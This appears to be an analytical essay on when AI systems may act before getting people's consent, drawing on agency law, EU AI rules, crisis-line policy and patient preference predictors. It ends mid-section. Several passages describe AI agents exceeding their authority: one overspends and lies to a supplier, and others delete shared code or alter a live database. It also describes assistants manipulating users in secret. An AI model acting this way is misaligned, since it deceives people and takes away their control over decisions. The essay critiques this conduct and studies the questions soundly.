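A Colorado case shows how specific the approval must be. After a car accident, a man's lawyer settled his claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The man then got $25,000 from a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court would not accept this argument without further investigation, because nothing he had signed indicated that taking the money would ratify the settlement.

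People can also accept what an agent did without releasing her from liability. DeMott cites an American rule that protects principals who ratify only to avoid a loss. Suppose an agent lends out her principal's money without permission, and the borrower goes bankrupt. The principal has to claim the money in the bankruptcy or lose it, but claiming it doesn't release the agent. A trial patient who stays in a study because she wants doctors to watch for side effects is in a similar position.

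Further limits protect the other party to the deal. The principal can wait to see how prices move before deciding, while the other party may think the deal is settled. Most of the legal systems DeMott compares therefore don't let the principal ratify only the parts he likes. American law also lets the other party withdraw until the principal ratifies, though English law does not. In Germany the other party can demand an answer from the principal, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal.

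Suppose a café owner lets an AI agent buy her coffee beans, up to £1,000 at a time. It finds a large discount and orders £6,000 worth, falsely telling the roaster that she is about to open a second café. If she learns all of this and tells the roaster she will take the beans, she has ratified the order. She can't take only £1,000 worth at the bulk price. She also becomes responsible for the lie, because a principal who ratifies a deal takes on the consequences of how the agent got it.

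It is less clear who the agent is. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, and AI agents have no legal personality. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that it is hard to hold the human who deployed them liable for what they do autonomously. The café owner is a person, so she can approve the order. But a court might decide that the AI was her tool, in which case the order was hers from the start and there was nothing to ratify. If a company runs the AI for her, the company may be her agent, and she can ratify what it did in her name.

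If the café owner refuses the beans, the roaster would normally have a claim against the agent who misled him, but he can't sue the AI. He would have to show that she gave him reason to believe the AI had authority, or find some ground for suing the company.

She may also struggle to learn the material facts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, warns that a person supervising an AI agent may see only its final output, that another company may control the logs, and that a confident account from the agent can make people trust it too readily. Like Milgram, the AI would be writing the explanation on which people base their approval. If its summary left out the lie about the second café, the owner's approval would not be properly informed.

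Under the Restatement, an agent has authority to act if she reasonably believes, in line with what the principal has communicated to her, that he wants her to act. This is stricter than Chwang's evidential standard, which accepts any good grounds for expecting consent. An AI that predicted from the café owner's browsing history that she would love the discount would probably still lack authority, even if it was right.

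### Helping someone who is away

The other body of law, which is closer to rescue, is what Roman lawyers called *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate. A typical case was repairing an absent owner's dilapidated house. Many European countries have inherited versions of it. According to Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, English and American law have no general equivalent and compensate the helper only in specific circumstances.

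Legal scholars have proposed non-binding model rules for Europe on "benevolent intervention in another's affairs". Under these rules, the helper must act mainly to benefit the absent person and must have a reasonable ground for acting. He has no such ground if he had a reasonable chance to find out what she wanted and didn't take it, or if he should have known that she would object.

While helping, he must take reasonable care and follow what he can assume are her wishes. As far as possible, he must tell her what he is doing and get her consent before doing anything more. Afterward, he must promptly report to her and hand over anything he obtained. He can claim his reasonable expenses.

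Under the model rules, the absent person's approval can also replace a reasonable ground for acting. A neighbour who climbed in through the window without a reasonable ground can still claim his expenses if she approves without undue delay. This is probably the closest legal drafting comes to Chwang's subsequent consent, though it mainly affects who pays.

These rules would favour Katya, who propped up her neighbour's porch before a hurricane. Suppose instead that, while she is at work, her AI home assistant sees on its camera that the porch is sagging and books a builder for €400. The AI cannot owe or claim money, so somebody else has to count as the helper. If Katya had told it to look after the neighbour's house, the helper would most obviously be her. If she had given it no instructions, it is doubtful whether anyone meant to benefit the neighbour. The company behind the assistant might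 have, but this is less plausible if it earns a commission from the builder.

The AI would also find it harder than Katya to show a reasonable ground for acting. She could not reach her neighbour, but an AI can send a message to his phone, email and hotel within a second. If he could have answered before the storm arrived, the AI should have asked. Once the porch is safe, the AI should ask again before having the builder replace the rotten timber.

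If the neighbour had been planning to demolish the porch, Katya might have to pay the builder herself. Jansen explains that courts have traditionally asked whether the help really was useful, or matched the absent person's wishes and interests. They have never accepted that a mistaken helper should recover his costs merely because he was careful. Emergency researchers are better protected, because a patient's later objection doesn't make her enrolment unlawful if they met the conditions when they started.

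Judges have also become wary of people who help strangers for money. French and German courts once let professionals charge for unrequested help more readily, but they grew stricter after claims involving unwanted medical services and firms that track down heirs without being asked. This caution seems wise, because an AI company could help millions of people without being asked and then bill each of them.

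If an AI's help causes damage, the person harmed may be able to sue the AI's manufacturer. Jenkins and colleagues note that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without being at fault. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury and damage to property or data. It might therefore help a man whose door an AI had broken, but not a café owner whose AI had ordered too many beans.

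### Testing AI on people in the European Union

The EU AI Act is stricter about asking first when companies test unfinished systems on the public. Article 60 lets developers test "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, in real conditions before they sell it. A national authority must approve the test plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval.

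Under *Article 61*, the developer must obtain each person's free and informed consent before the test begins. It must tell a job applicant, for example, what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for the AI's decision to be reversed. She can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have her personal data deleted. People must be able to effectively reverse or disregard the AI's decisions.

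There is an exception for law enforcement. The police may run a test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people tested and that their personal data is deleted afterward. This resembles a deceptive psychology study without the debriefing, because the exception itself doesn't require anyone to tell people that they were tested. People who never found out would have little chance to dispute a claim that the test did them no harm.

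Neither article has an exception for medical emergencies, although European law on medical devices does. A company that wanted to test a new high-risk monitoring system on people who live alone would have to get their consent when it installed the system, rather than waiting until one of them collapsed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, extended such testing to more products but kept the consent requirement. A new *Article 60a* lets countries permit road, rail and aviation tests under their own rules. Those rules must include consent and the right to withdraw, but they need not include the requirement that the AI's decisions can be reversed. This omission is understandable because some decisions, such as an emergency stop on a motorway, cannot be reversed. The consent requirement covers people who "participate" in a test, which arguably excludes a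 pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car.

The July regulation also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Its preamble allows doctors to use such images for diagnosis and treatment when a patient can't consent, for instance in an emergency. In this case European AI law accepts acting before getting consent, but only for the patient's own care and under existing medical law.

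### The ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has also prohibited some AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques substantially distort people's behaviour, or are intended to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

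The assistant that secretly steers a user away from gambling might therefore be legal. It manipulates him, but if the only result is that he has more money, it has not caused the kind of harm the ban requires. An assistant that used the same methods to make him bet more would probably be illegal. His later approval doesn't formally matter in either case, though a court might treat it as evidence about harm.

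In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed exempting approved therapies from the ban if people had given specific informed consent. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) warned against relying on this because the EU's medicines agency did not regulate digital therapies. The final article omits the exemption. The Act's preamble says instead that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, and mentions explicit consent as an example.

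Franklin and colleagues also criticised the draft for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences. An AI could change what someone wants now, and the harmful behaviour might follow only much later. The final ban still refers to behaviour. It could cover an AI that talked Bob into sending his savings to a fraudster, but it would be harder to apply to one that slowly turned him into a conspiracy theorist who was happy with his beliefs.

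### What developers tell their models

Developers write their own rules for how their models should behave. These rules address unauthorised action more directly than most legislation does, but they are not laws, and training does not guarantee that a model will follow them.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. It doesn't follow that Claude may take a drastic step whenever it predicts that they would approve.

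The constitution recognises that stopping to ask causes delays, especially during long tasks. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask questions while it keeps working, or make choices that people can easily see and undo. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. An AI agent clearing out old files could therefore move them to another folder without asking, but should check before permanently deleting them.

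It also covers approvals that another AI passes on. If that AI had no authority to give the approval itself, Claude should treat its message only as a report that somebody approved. This would matter if the café owner's purchasing agent told a payment agent that she had agreed to spend £6,000.

In September 2025, OpenAI added rules on autonomy to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these rules, a model should keep to an agreed scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. It should try to limit side effects and make them reversible, and check with the user when unsure whether he would accept them.

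Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, states more bluntly that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A strict rule like this will sometimes produce a bad result, for example when an agent could have prevented a serious mistake by using a password nobody had given it. But the agent doesn't have to judge whether its reasons for breaking the rules are good enough, which is the judgement most likely to go wrong when it is strongly motivated to finish the task.

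Anthropic's constitution treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. The gambling assistant fails this test because its method depends on the user not knowing about it. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts. The gambling assistant might reply that it was pursuing the gambler's interests, so Anthropic's test is better for a well-meaning AI.

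### Do people read what they approve?

Most of these rules rely on someone being there to say yes or no. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. This could mean that nearly all the requests were sensible, or that people had stopped reading them. Anthropic worried about the second possibility and built an automatic check to make some of the decisions instead.

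Research on older technology supports the worry. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, examined how people responded to permission requests when installing phone apps. Only 17% of observed participants paid attention to the requests. In an accompanying survey, 3% of respondents could answer all the questions about what the permissions meant. People are unlikely to become more attentive as the requests multiply, although a programmer using an AI agent may read them more carefully than someone installing a game on a phone.

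Anthropic also described cases in which its agents went further than users intended. One deleted shared copies of code after misunderstanding an instruction, and another tried to change a live database. These agents seem to have been overeager to finish the job rather than hostile to the user. We can't tell from a handful of incidents how often this happens, and a rate would mean little unless we also knew how much damage each mistake did.

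A person who clicks "allow" without reading has given prior consent in form only. She is like the cyclist who was too tired to read the leaflet, except that the agent will take her click as permission. Jenkins and colleagues set a higher standard for human oversight, under which the person responsible needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act, and a procedure for escalating and correcting problems. An agent that works faster than she can read undermines her power to intervene and her understanding of what is happening.

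The law of agency offers a partial remedy for repeated permission requests. Under the Restatement, a principal can consent in advance to a specified type of act, not just a single transaction, as long as the agent has disclosed the material facts and such acts can be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A user could then read one careful request about moving files instead of clicking through two hundred. This would not help with an action that nobody had foreseen.

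### Who decides in advance

Under 21 CFR 50.24, the American rule on emergency research without consent, outsiders review a study and decide whether it may go ahead before it enrols any patients. An ethics board documents its findings on each condition, the FDA authorises the study, and community members have a chance to comment. AI developers' rules include no such outside review. The company that writes the rules also trains the model and largely judges for itself whether the model complies.

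Several remedies in European law apply only after an AI has acted. As set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), authorities can give a company at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. They can also act against a system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous. Anyone may complain to them. People seriously affected by a decision involving certain high-risk systems can demand an explanation, but this right does not cover systems that run critical infrastructure, so a family that lost power in a blackout could not use it.

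The emergency research rule also gives permission, whereas developers' rules mostly restrict the model. A hospital that wants to treat unconscious patients in a trial can apply to do so, and knows what it has to prove. A developer that wants its AI to unlock doors when someone collapses has no comparable general procedure for getting outside approval in advance. It can ask its customers for consent when they set up the system, but a visitor who collapses hasn't agreed to anything, and nobody independent has considered the risks on the visitor's behalf.

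## Which conditions could justify an AI in acting on one person before asking?

An outside body that approved such systems would need a standard to judge them by. The rules on emergency research, the law on helping absent neighbours and the philosophers' objections to later consent suggest nine conditions:

- The person faces serious and imminent harm. Without this condition, an AI could interfere whenever it thought someone would be slightly better off.
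- Nobody entitled to decide can answer in time. The AI must try the person herself and then a surrogate, so it can't skip the question merely because asking is a nuisance.
- The AI knows of no refusal, and has checked where it reasonably can. This protects people who made up their minds before they lost the ability to say so.
- The action is likely to benefit this person. Otherwise an AI could use people who can't object to help others, or to collect data for its maker.
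- The AI takes the smallest step that would work, and prefers steps that someone can undo. This limits the damage if it has misread the situation.
- A body independent of the AI and its maker has approved this type of action in advance. An AI that is wrong about what is good for people will probably also be wrong about whether it may act.
- The person promptly gets a full account of what happened. Nobody can object to something she never hears about.
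- If she objects, the action stops, and somebody repairs the damage or pays for it. This makes her refusal count for something and gives the maker a reason to be careful.
- The AI has not influenced the answer she gives. Otherwise it could produce the approval that it then reports.

The person's later answer can't make the original act permissible, so before the AI acts, its maker must have a way to send the person an account of what it did, a way to stop, and money for compensation. An AI that acts without these acts wrongly, even if the person is later delighted.

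A company may reasonably be required to get a committee's approval for how its AI will treat every user who collapses, even though a passer-by needs none to give a stranger chest compressions. The passer-by has to decide on the spot, but the company decides months ahead, so there is time for somebody else to check the decision.

The American rule on emergency research also deals with companies that look for a lenient reviewer. Under the eCFR text, an ethics board that rejects a study must give its reasons in writing, and the company must pass them to the FDA and to any other board it asks to review substantially the same study. An AI company without such a duty could keep applying to different reviewers until one approved.

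### A man on the kitchen floor

Suppose an AI monitor detects that a man has fallen in his kitchen and isn't moving. The Apple Watch already handles a version of this. When it detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist and sounds an alarm, and if he stays still for about a minute, it calls emergency services. Apple turns the feature on automatically for users who have given their age as 55 or over, so some of them never chose it.

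This case is easy because the man seems unable to answer. The alarm asks whether he is all right and gets no reply, so the AI isn't overriding any decision of his. If there is time, it could first ring a neighbour who has a key. If his heart may have stopped, it should call the ambulance at once, because a smaller step would not work. It should send the crew his address and drug allergies, but not his psychiatric history, which they don't need to help him.

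The best argument against letting the AI call an ambulance when it detects a fall is that it will sometimes be wrong. The wearer may have taken the device off and dropped it, and while an ambulance crew is breaking down his door, it can't treat someone else. That is a reason to test the detector and to pay for the door, but hardly a reason to leave people who have fallen without help.

The case is harder when a man has signed a refusal of resuscitation. He may still want help with a broken hip, so the monitor should call an ambulance and pass on the refusal. If he has told it never to summon an ambulance for any reason, it should obey him under the condition about known refusals. Some people will find this callous, since he may not have been thinking of a broken hip, so the maker should ask him about such cases when he gives the instruction.

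### A suicidal adult who says no

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself next week. She is sober, understands what she is saying, and asks the chatbot not to tell anyone. Because of this known refusal, these conditions do not allow the chatbot to alert anyone. It may still urge her to call a crisis line or a friend, and it should keep doing so.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has taken roughly this position for adults. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people but was not reporting users at risk of self-harm, to respect their privacy. Under *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it similarly notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others but directs people who may harm themselves to crisis services, professionals or people they trust.

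Teenagers usually have a parent who is entitled to take part in the decision. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their child's if its systems and reviewers find signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of failures in this protection.

Human crisis lines in the United States go further with adults. Under the 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors must first work with the caller on the least invasive way to keep her safe. If she is at imminent risk and still can't or won't protect herself, or if an attempt is under way, they must send emergency services with or without her consent. A supervisor must be available at all hours and review every such dispatch, ideally within 72 hours.

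Counsellors seldom intervene without a caller's consent. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports that around 1% of nearly two million calls between 2019 and 2023 led to an involuntary rescue. Among callers judged to be at imminent risk, about a quarter had emergency services sent with their consent and another quarter without it.

The argument for overriding the woman's refusal is that she may not have decided to die. Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers the 988 line, writes in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2022) that people considering suicide are typically ambivalent about it. An unwanted alert may leave her furious and embarrassed, but her death would be irreversible.

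A person in danger may also have told no one but the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. Her mother knew that she was anxious and had begun to speak of depression. But Rottenberg had confided her suicidal thoughts only to the chatbot, not to her parents, therapist or best friend. Her case makes it hard to be sure that the chatbot should have kept quiet.

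However, the alert can do harm, depending on what it sets off. Emanuel and co-authors studied Americans whom physicians evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation. They focused on cases where physicians would disagree about detention, and relied on people being assigned to physicians largely by chance. *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* reports that detention in these cases raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. Lost earnings and disrupted housing may be part of the reason. The result doesn't apply to people whom every physician would detain, or to a quiet message to a friend, but it undermines the idea that intervening is always the cautious choice.

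Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024) draws on a survey and interviews with people who have used crisis lines, and calls for an end to all interventions without consent. People may stop asking for help if they expect the police. In a Pew survey cited by CBS News, around one in five adults feared that calling 988 would bring the police or force them into hospital. A chatbot that alerted others against users' wishes might lose the users who, like Rottenberg, were telling nobody else.

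A chatbot is also in a weaker position than a counsellor to act before asking. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If the system wrongly raised the alarm for 1% of them, it would affect more than 10,000 people a week.

The crisis line's argument is strongest when the woman's refusal is in doubt, for instance because she seems to be hearing voices or is very drunk. If she says she has begun an attempt and then stops replying, her case is much like that of the man on the kitchen floor. But if she is lucid and her plan is a week away, there is still time to persuade her. Others will reasonably think saving a life justifies breaking one confidence. Both sides should prefer to have asked her months earlier what she would want.

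### Filming a child's resuscitation

*Who Is in the Room?* suggests that AI recording of a child's resuscitation could begin under the hospital's authority. Within 48 hours, the family would receive a digital form explaining each possible use of the recording, such as discussing the case with the staff, training other staff or developing algorithms. The parents could allow or restrict each use separately, and the most restrictive option would apply until they did.

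Whether this is acceptable depends mainly on whether it can be undone. A hospital can delete a recording that nobody has watched, but once a company has trained a model on it, deleting the file does not remove what the model learned. So the hospital may record first only if it actually locks the footage until the parents answer. The 48-hour deadline should apply to the hospital, not the parents, some of whom will be arranging a funeral. It would also be kinder for a person to contact the parents.

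The proposal does not clearly meet the condition about benefit. The footage may help this child a little if doctors need to check when they gave a drug, but using it to train staff and improve algorithms would mostly help later patients. It seems reasonable to relax the condition here, because a recording that nobody watches does the child very little harm.

The best reply is that recording can change the care, and deleting the recording would not undo that. In one study the paper cites, staff cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when someone was observing them and 1.48 times when nobody was. That change is welcome, but staff who know they are on camera may also avoid a decision that is unusual but right, or hold back from comforting a parent. A hospital could study these effects before deciding, and the paper recommends that evaluations report them.

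Researchers might object that the strict default will deprive them of footage, especially from bereaved families, so algorithms will be trained mostly on resuscitations that succeeded. CATCH had the same problem with its data. That loss is real, but developers can look for other footage. Since the parents' permission is not the child's, the hospital should ask the child once they are old enough, if it still has the recording.

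### A secret campaign against smoking

An AI assistant that reads a smoker the news every morning starts choosing more stories about lung disease. It also mentions his friends who have quit smoking, and after three months he quits too. Smoking kills up to half of the people who never quit, so the harm is serious and he has clearly benefited. He can also undo the result by starting again.

The assistant was not justified in acting first, because it could have asked him on any of those mornings. The harm was years away, and he was listening and had the right to decide.

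The best defence is based on addiction. Most smokers say they would like to stop, and this man may regard his craving as an affliction, as the patient in Enoch's example regards his fear of needles. If so, perhaps the assistant was only helping him do what he already wanted.

But if he does want to stop, he will probably agree when the assistant asks whether it may nudge him without pointing out every nudge. The nudges can then stay hidden with his consent. If he says no, a secret campaign would override his decision. An addict might refuse and wish he hadn't, but the assistant can still try to persuade him openly. In *Just the Facts*, warning people beforehand did not detectably weaken the AI's arguments. That result concerns conspiracy theories and may not carry over to nicotine, but open persuasion is worth trying before secrecy.

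### Changing what someone cares about

Suppose a companion app gradually makes an ambitious lawyer lose interest in her career. After a year she cares mainly about her family and her garden, and she is happier. When the company tells her what the app did, she thanks it.

The AI has changed the standard by which she judges, so it has influenced any answer she gives. That is enough to decide the case, but a remedy would also be impossible. For most actions, a good remedy can make up for some uncertainty about whether the AI should have acted. If her sister complained on behalf of the person she used to be, the company could try to restore the woman's ambition, but that would change her values a second time, now over her refusal. Compensating her would be absurd, since she doesn't think she has lost anything.

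People change each other's values all the time without permission, and parents do this throughout a child's upbringing. Children have to acquire values from somewhere, but the lawyer already had her own, so the example of parents doesn't justify changing hers without asking.

Severe anorexia is a better counterexample. Many countries allow doctors to treat a patient who is close to starving even if she refuses, and the doctors hope she will come to care less about being thin. This treatment aims at a lasting change in what she values, and many people think it is justified. But it differs from the app because the patient may soon die, she knows she is being treated, and a court or tribunal can often review the decision. She also usually had other values before she fell ill, so her doctors can reasonably say they are trying to restore them. An AI might help with such treatment, but this example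 doesn't justify its trying to improve the values of someone who is well.

### Does a fast AI have less time to ask?

Whether an AI has time to ask first depends on how soon the harm will occur, not on how fast the AI can act. Because an AI can act in a fraction of a second, asking a human anything will look like a delay. But if a stroke patient's doctors would have time to phone her daughter, an AI would too.

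An AI that can reach people faster should therefore have a narrower exception for acting before asking. A hospital team might need forty minutes to find the daughter's number, while an AI could find it in seconds, call her and her two brothers at once, and speak to each in their own language. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) mentions systems that directly ask patients about their preferences or obtain their consent. The daughter still needs time to think, so she should get the time such a system saves on searching.

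An AI may also be able to ask before the emergency. American cardiac arrest trials can skip consent partly because nobody knows beforehand who the patients will be. If an AI could identify the few thousand people in a city most likely to have a cardiac arrest this year, researchers could write to ask for their consent. But some healthy people would learn from the letter that they were considered at high risk of cardiac arrest. The AI would also have to search everyone's medical records to decide whom to contact, which arguably makes this an unreasonable way to ask.

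Some harms happen too fast for anyone to be asked first. A car that brakes for a child in the road can't consult the driver, but the manufacturer could have explained the automatic braking when it sold him the car. A claim that there was no time to ask should therefore cover the whole period since the system was installed. If a company had two years to ask and never did, it caused the lack of time.

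### Instructions given in advance

ChatGPT now has a feature that collects such instructions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult can name one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated systems later detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree it is serious, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but includes none of the conversation.

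This system meets several of the conditions unusually well. The user has agreed beforehand, she is told about the alert before it goes out, and the alert reveals very little to a person she chose. There is no independent approval, because OpenAI runs the system and reviews the cases itself, although it took outside advice on the design.

ChatGPT alerts nobody unless the user has a contact on file, and few users may know that the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter checked with her editor and several other users, and ChatGPT had not mentioned the feature to any of them. When a colleague opened a new account and asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first told her that she might be thinking of another app.

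Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that all users should ideally be offered the feature before they are in an emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people who had been suicidal similarly said they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, said that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, often because they believe they are a burden. The feature may therefore miss people like Rottenberg. Asking every new user to choose yes or no would at least reach them on an ordinary day.

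An instruction can also conflict with what the person wants later. Suppose a woman names her brother as her contact in January, and in June, when ChatGPT warns her that it may contact him, she tells it not to. Users can remove their contact at any time, which respects her present refusal but may defeat the purpose of planning ahead. Dougherty's exception for people who refuse in an unsuitable state of mind might apply here, since she may have been worried about exactly that in January. The company could let her decide in advance by asking, when she names him, whether a later "no" should cancel the alert or whether removing a contact should take a day to take effect.

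Advance instructions will never cover every situation. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people do not write an advance medical directive, and that those who do often leave out the situation that arises. A visitor who collapses in someone's kitchen has given the monitor no instructions. In such cases, an AI might try to predict what the person would have said.

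### Can a prediction replace an answer?

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor for people who can no longer decide for themselves. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their treatment preferences, and a statistical model would use a patient's age, religion, education and similar facts to estimate what she would choose. Critics objected that this treats her as a member of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a personalised version, a language model trained further on material by or about the patient, such as her emails and health records.

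Models have so far predicted people's treatment preferences with moderate accuracy. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%. All three models the researchers built, including one that used only demographic data, did better than the people's own partners. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports about 70% accuracy for GPT-4, which predicted people's choices between treatments after seeing some of their other choices.

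The model is 70.6% accurate, so it is wrong about roughly three people in ten. That accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because there are only two possible answers. In a group where 65% want resuscitation, a program that always predicts "yes" is right 65% of the time.

Higher accuracy figures need careful interpretation. An early prototype described in NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, but some may have gone along with its suggestion if they saw it before choosing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. That figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so the model's raw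 accuracy was lower.

Giving a language model some of a person's past decisions does not always help it predict their other decisions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 examples of how an individual would allocate donated kidneys, and the models' predictions barely improved. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82% when people had to choose a patient and 76% when they could also be undecided. So the examples contained enough information, but the language models did not use it well.

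Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better models would not solve the basic problem. If the patient's emails and posts reveal what she wanted, her family and doctors should read them directly, because a model trained on them does not preserve when she wrote something, to whom, or whether she was joking. If they don't reveal it, the model fills the gap with what people in general tend to say, while imitating her style, which could easily mislead a distressed family. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word with their date and context, leaving the judgement to people.

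Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that explains its answer by citing an email in which a man named John wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Earp and colleagues think relatives could assess this reason alongside everything else they know about him. On Marchegiani's view, the email is useful but the prediction adds nothing to it.

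Marchegiani is probably right about John, but less clearly right about patients who left only faint clues to their wishes. A model might combine a hundred such clues into a better guess than a sister could make, and some patients have no sister to ask. If an unconscious woman cares more about getting the treatment she wants than about how it was chosen, she has little reason to object to a statistical guess. But for an AI deciding whether to act first, the search tool has a further advantage. It can find the one message in which she said no, which a predictor's 90% chance of "yes" may obscure.

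Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* also warns that if predictors become very good, relatives and doctors might feel obliged to follow them, even when they think something else would be better for the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor should inform human surrogates rather than replace them. That is sensible when a decision takes days, but less helpful in an emergency. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that a predictor must suit decisions made under time pressure, such as those after a severe brain injury, to be of any clinical use.

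A prediction about someone who can't answer is also difficult to check. She may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants, so her later answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on healthy people with imagined cases, and on patients shortly before they lose the ability to decide. Such tests can show that a predictor is more accurate than a relative's guess on average, which is enough to make it useful when nobody can ask the patient.

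Predicting that a person would consent is not enough when somebody can ask her. Even if a predictor is right 99.9% of the time, a woman who is awake can still refuse, ask what she would lose, or agree only on certain conditions. The cosmetic surgeon wronged his patient even though his prediction was correct. Nobody could know that the predictor was right so often, either, unless people kept answering for themselves.

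An AI can reasonably act without asking each time if the person has given it the authority in advance. If a pipe bursts while a woman is asleep, she might prefer her home assistant to turn off the water and tell her at breakfast. She can tell it so once, and add that it may spend up to £50 on her behalf and must never answer her email. The assistant can then use its predictions to decide how to act within those limits. An accurate guess that she would have given these instructions would not have given it the authority to act.

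Predictions can also make it easier to ask people what they want. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for people to correct and approve while they are still well. More people might then have one, since correcting a draft is easier than writing one. But they may approve it as carelessly as they approve permission requests on their phones. Leaving the most serious questions blank, such as whether they want resuscitation, would be safer because they would have to answer those themselves.

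## Can a whole population approve an AI's action after the fact?

One woman can set limits for the assistant in her own home. But a company may run the same assistant in a million homes, and an AI that controls a power grid affects people who have never given it instructions.

### The same policy for a million people

Suppose an AI acts before asking in a million separate cases, and each person has a 90% chance of approving afterward. If the cases are independent, the number who do not approve will almost certainly fall between 99,000 and 101,000. When the AI acts on one person, its maker can hope that she will approve. With a million people, the maker no longer has that excuse, because it knows in advance roughly how many will not approve, though not who they are.

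Whether this makes the policy wrong depends on what justified it. If the AI called ambulances for people who had collapsed and could not answer, the emergency justified the calls, even those people later complain about. But if the company's only defence is that most people approve, it has no justification for what the AI did to the other 100,000.

Disapproval also adds up when an AI acts on the same people repeatedly. If it acts ten times a year and each person has an independent 90% chance of approving each time, about 65% of people will disapprove at least once. If the same people object every time, the share stays at 10%, but each of them has ten grievances. Overall approval can also be high when disapproval is much more common in one group. If a tenth of the million belong to a minority and half of that minority disapprove, overall approval is still 90% if about 94% of everyone else approves.

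People who object can still opt out, since the company can record their objections and never act on those people again without asking. It can also test the policy on 1,000 people before applying it to a million. If 100 of them object, the company can find out why before it acts on another 99,900 people who would object at the same rate. A company that applies the policy to everyone at once loses this chance and risks making the same mistake a million times, whereas a thousand ambulance crews tend to make different mistakes.

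### One action for everybody

When an AI cuts off a city to save the rest of the power grid, residents can't opt out of the blackout the way a patient can withdraw from a trial. Requiring everyone's consent in advance would not solve this, because a single resident could then block the blackout and let the whole grid fail, which nobody has consented to. Whatever the AI does, it imposes something on people who did not agree to it, so there must be some way to combine their individual answers.

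A vote after the event, the obvious way to seek a population's approval, can be misleading. Suppose the grid serves ten million people, and the AI cuts off one million of them. If 90% of those who kept their power approve, and only 20% of those who lost it do, the overall approval rate is 83%, with nearly all of that approval coming from people who benefited and kept their power.

### When some people refuse a rescue

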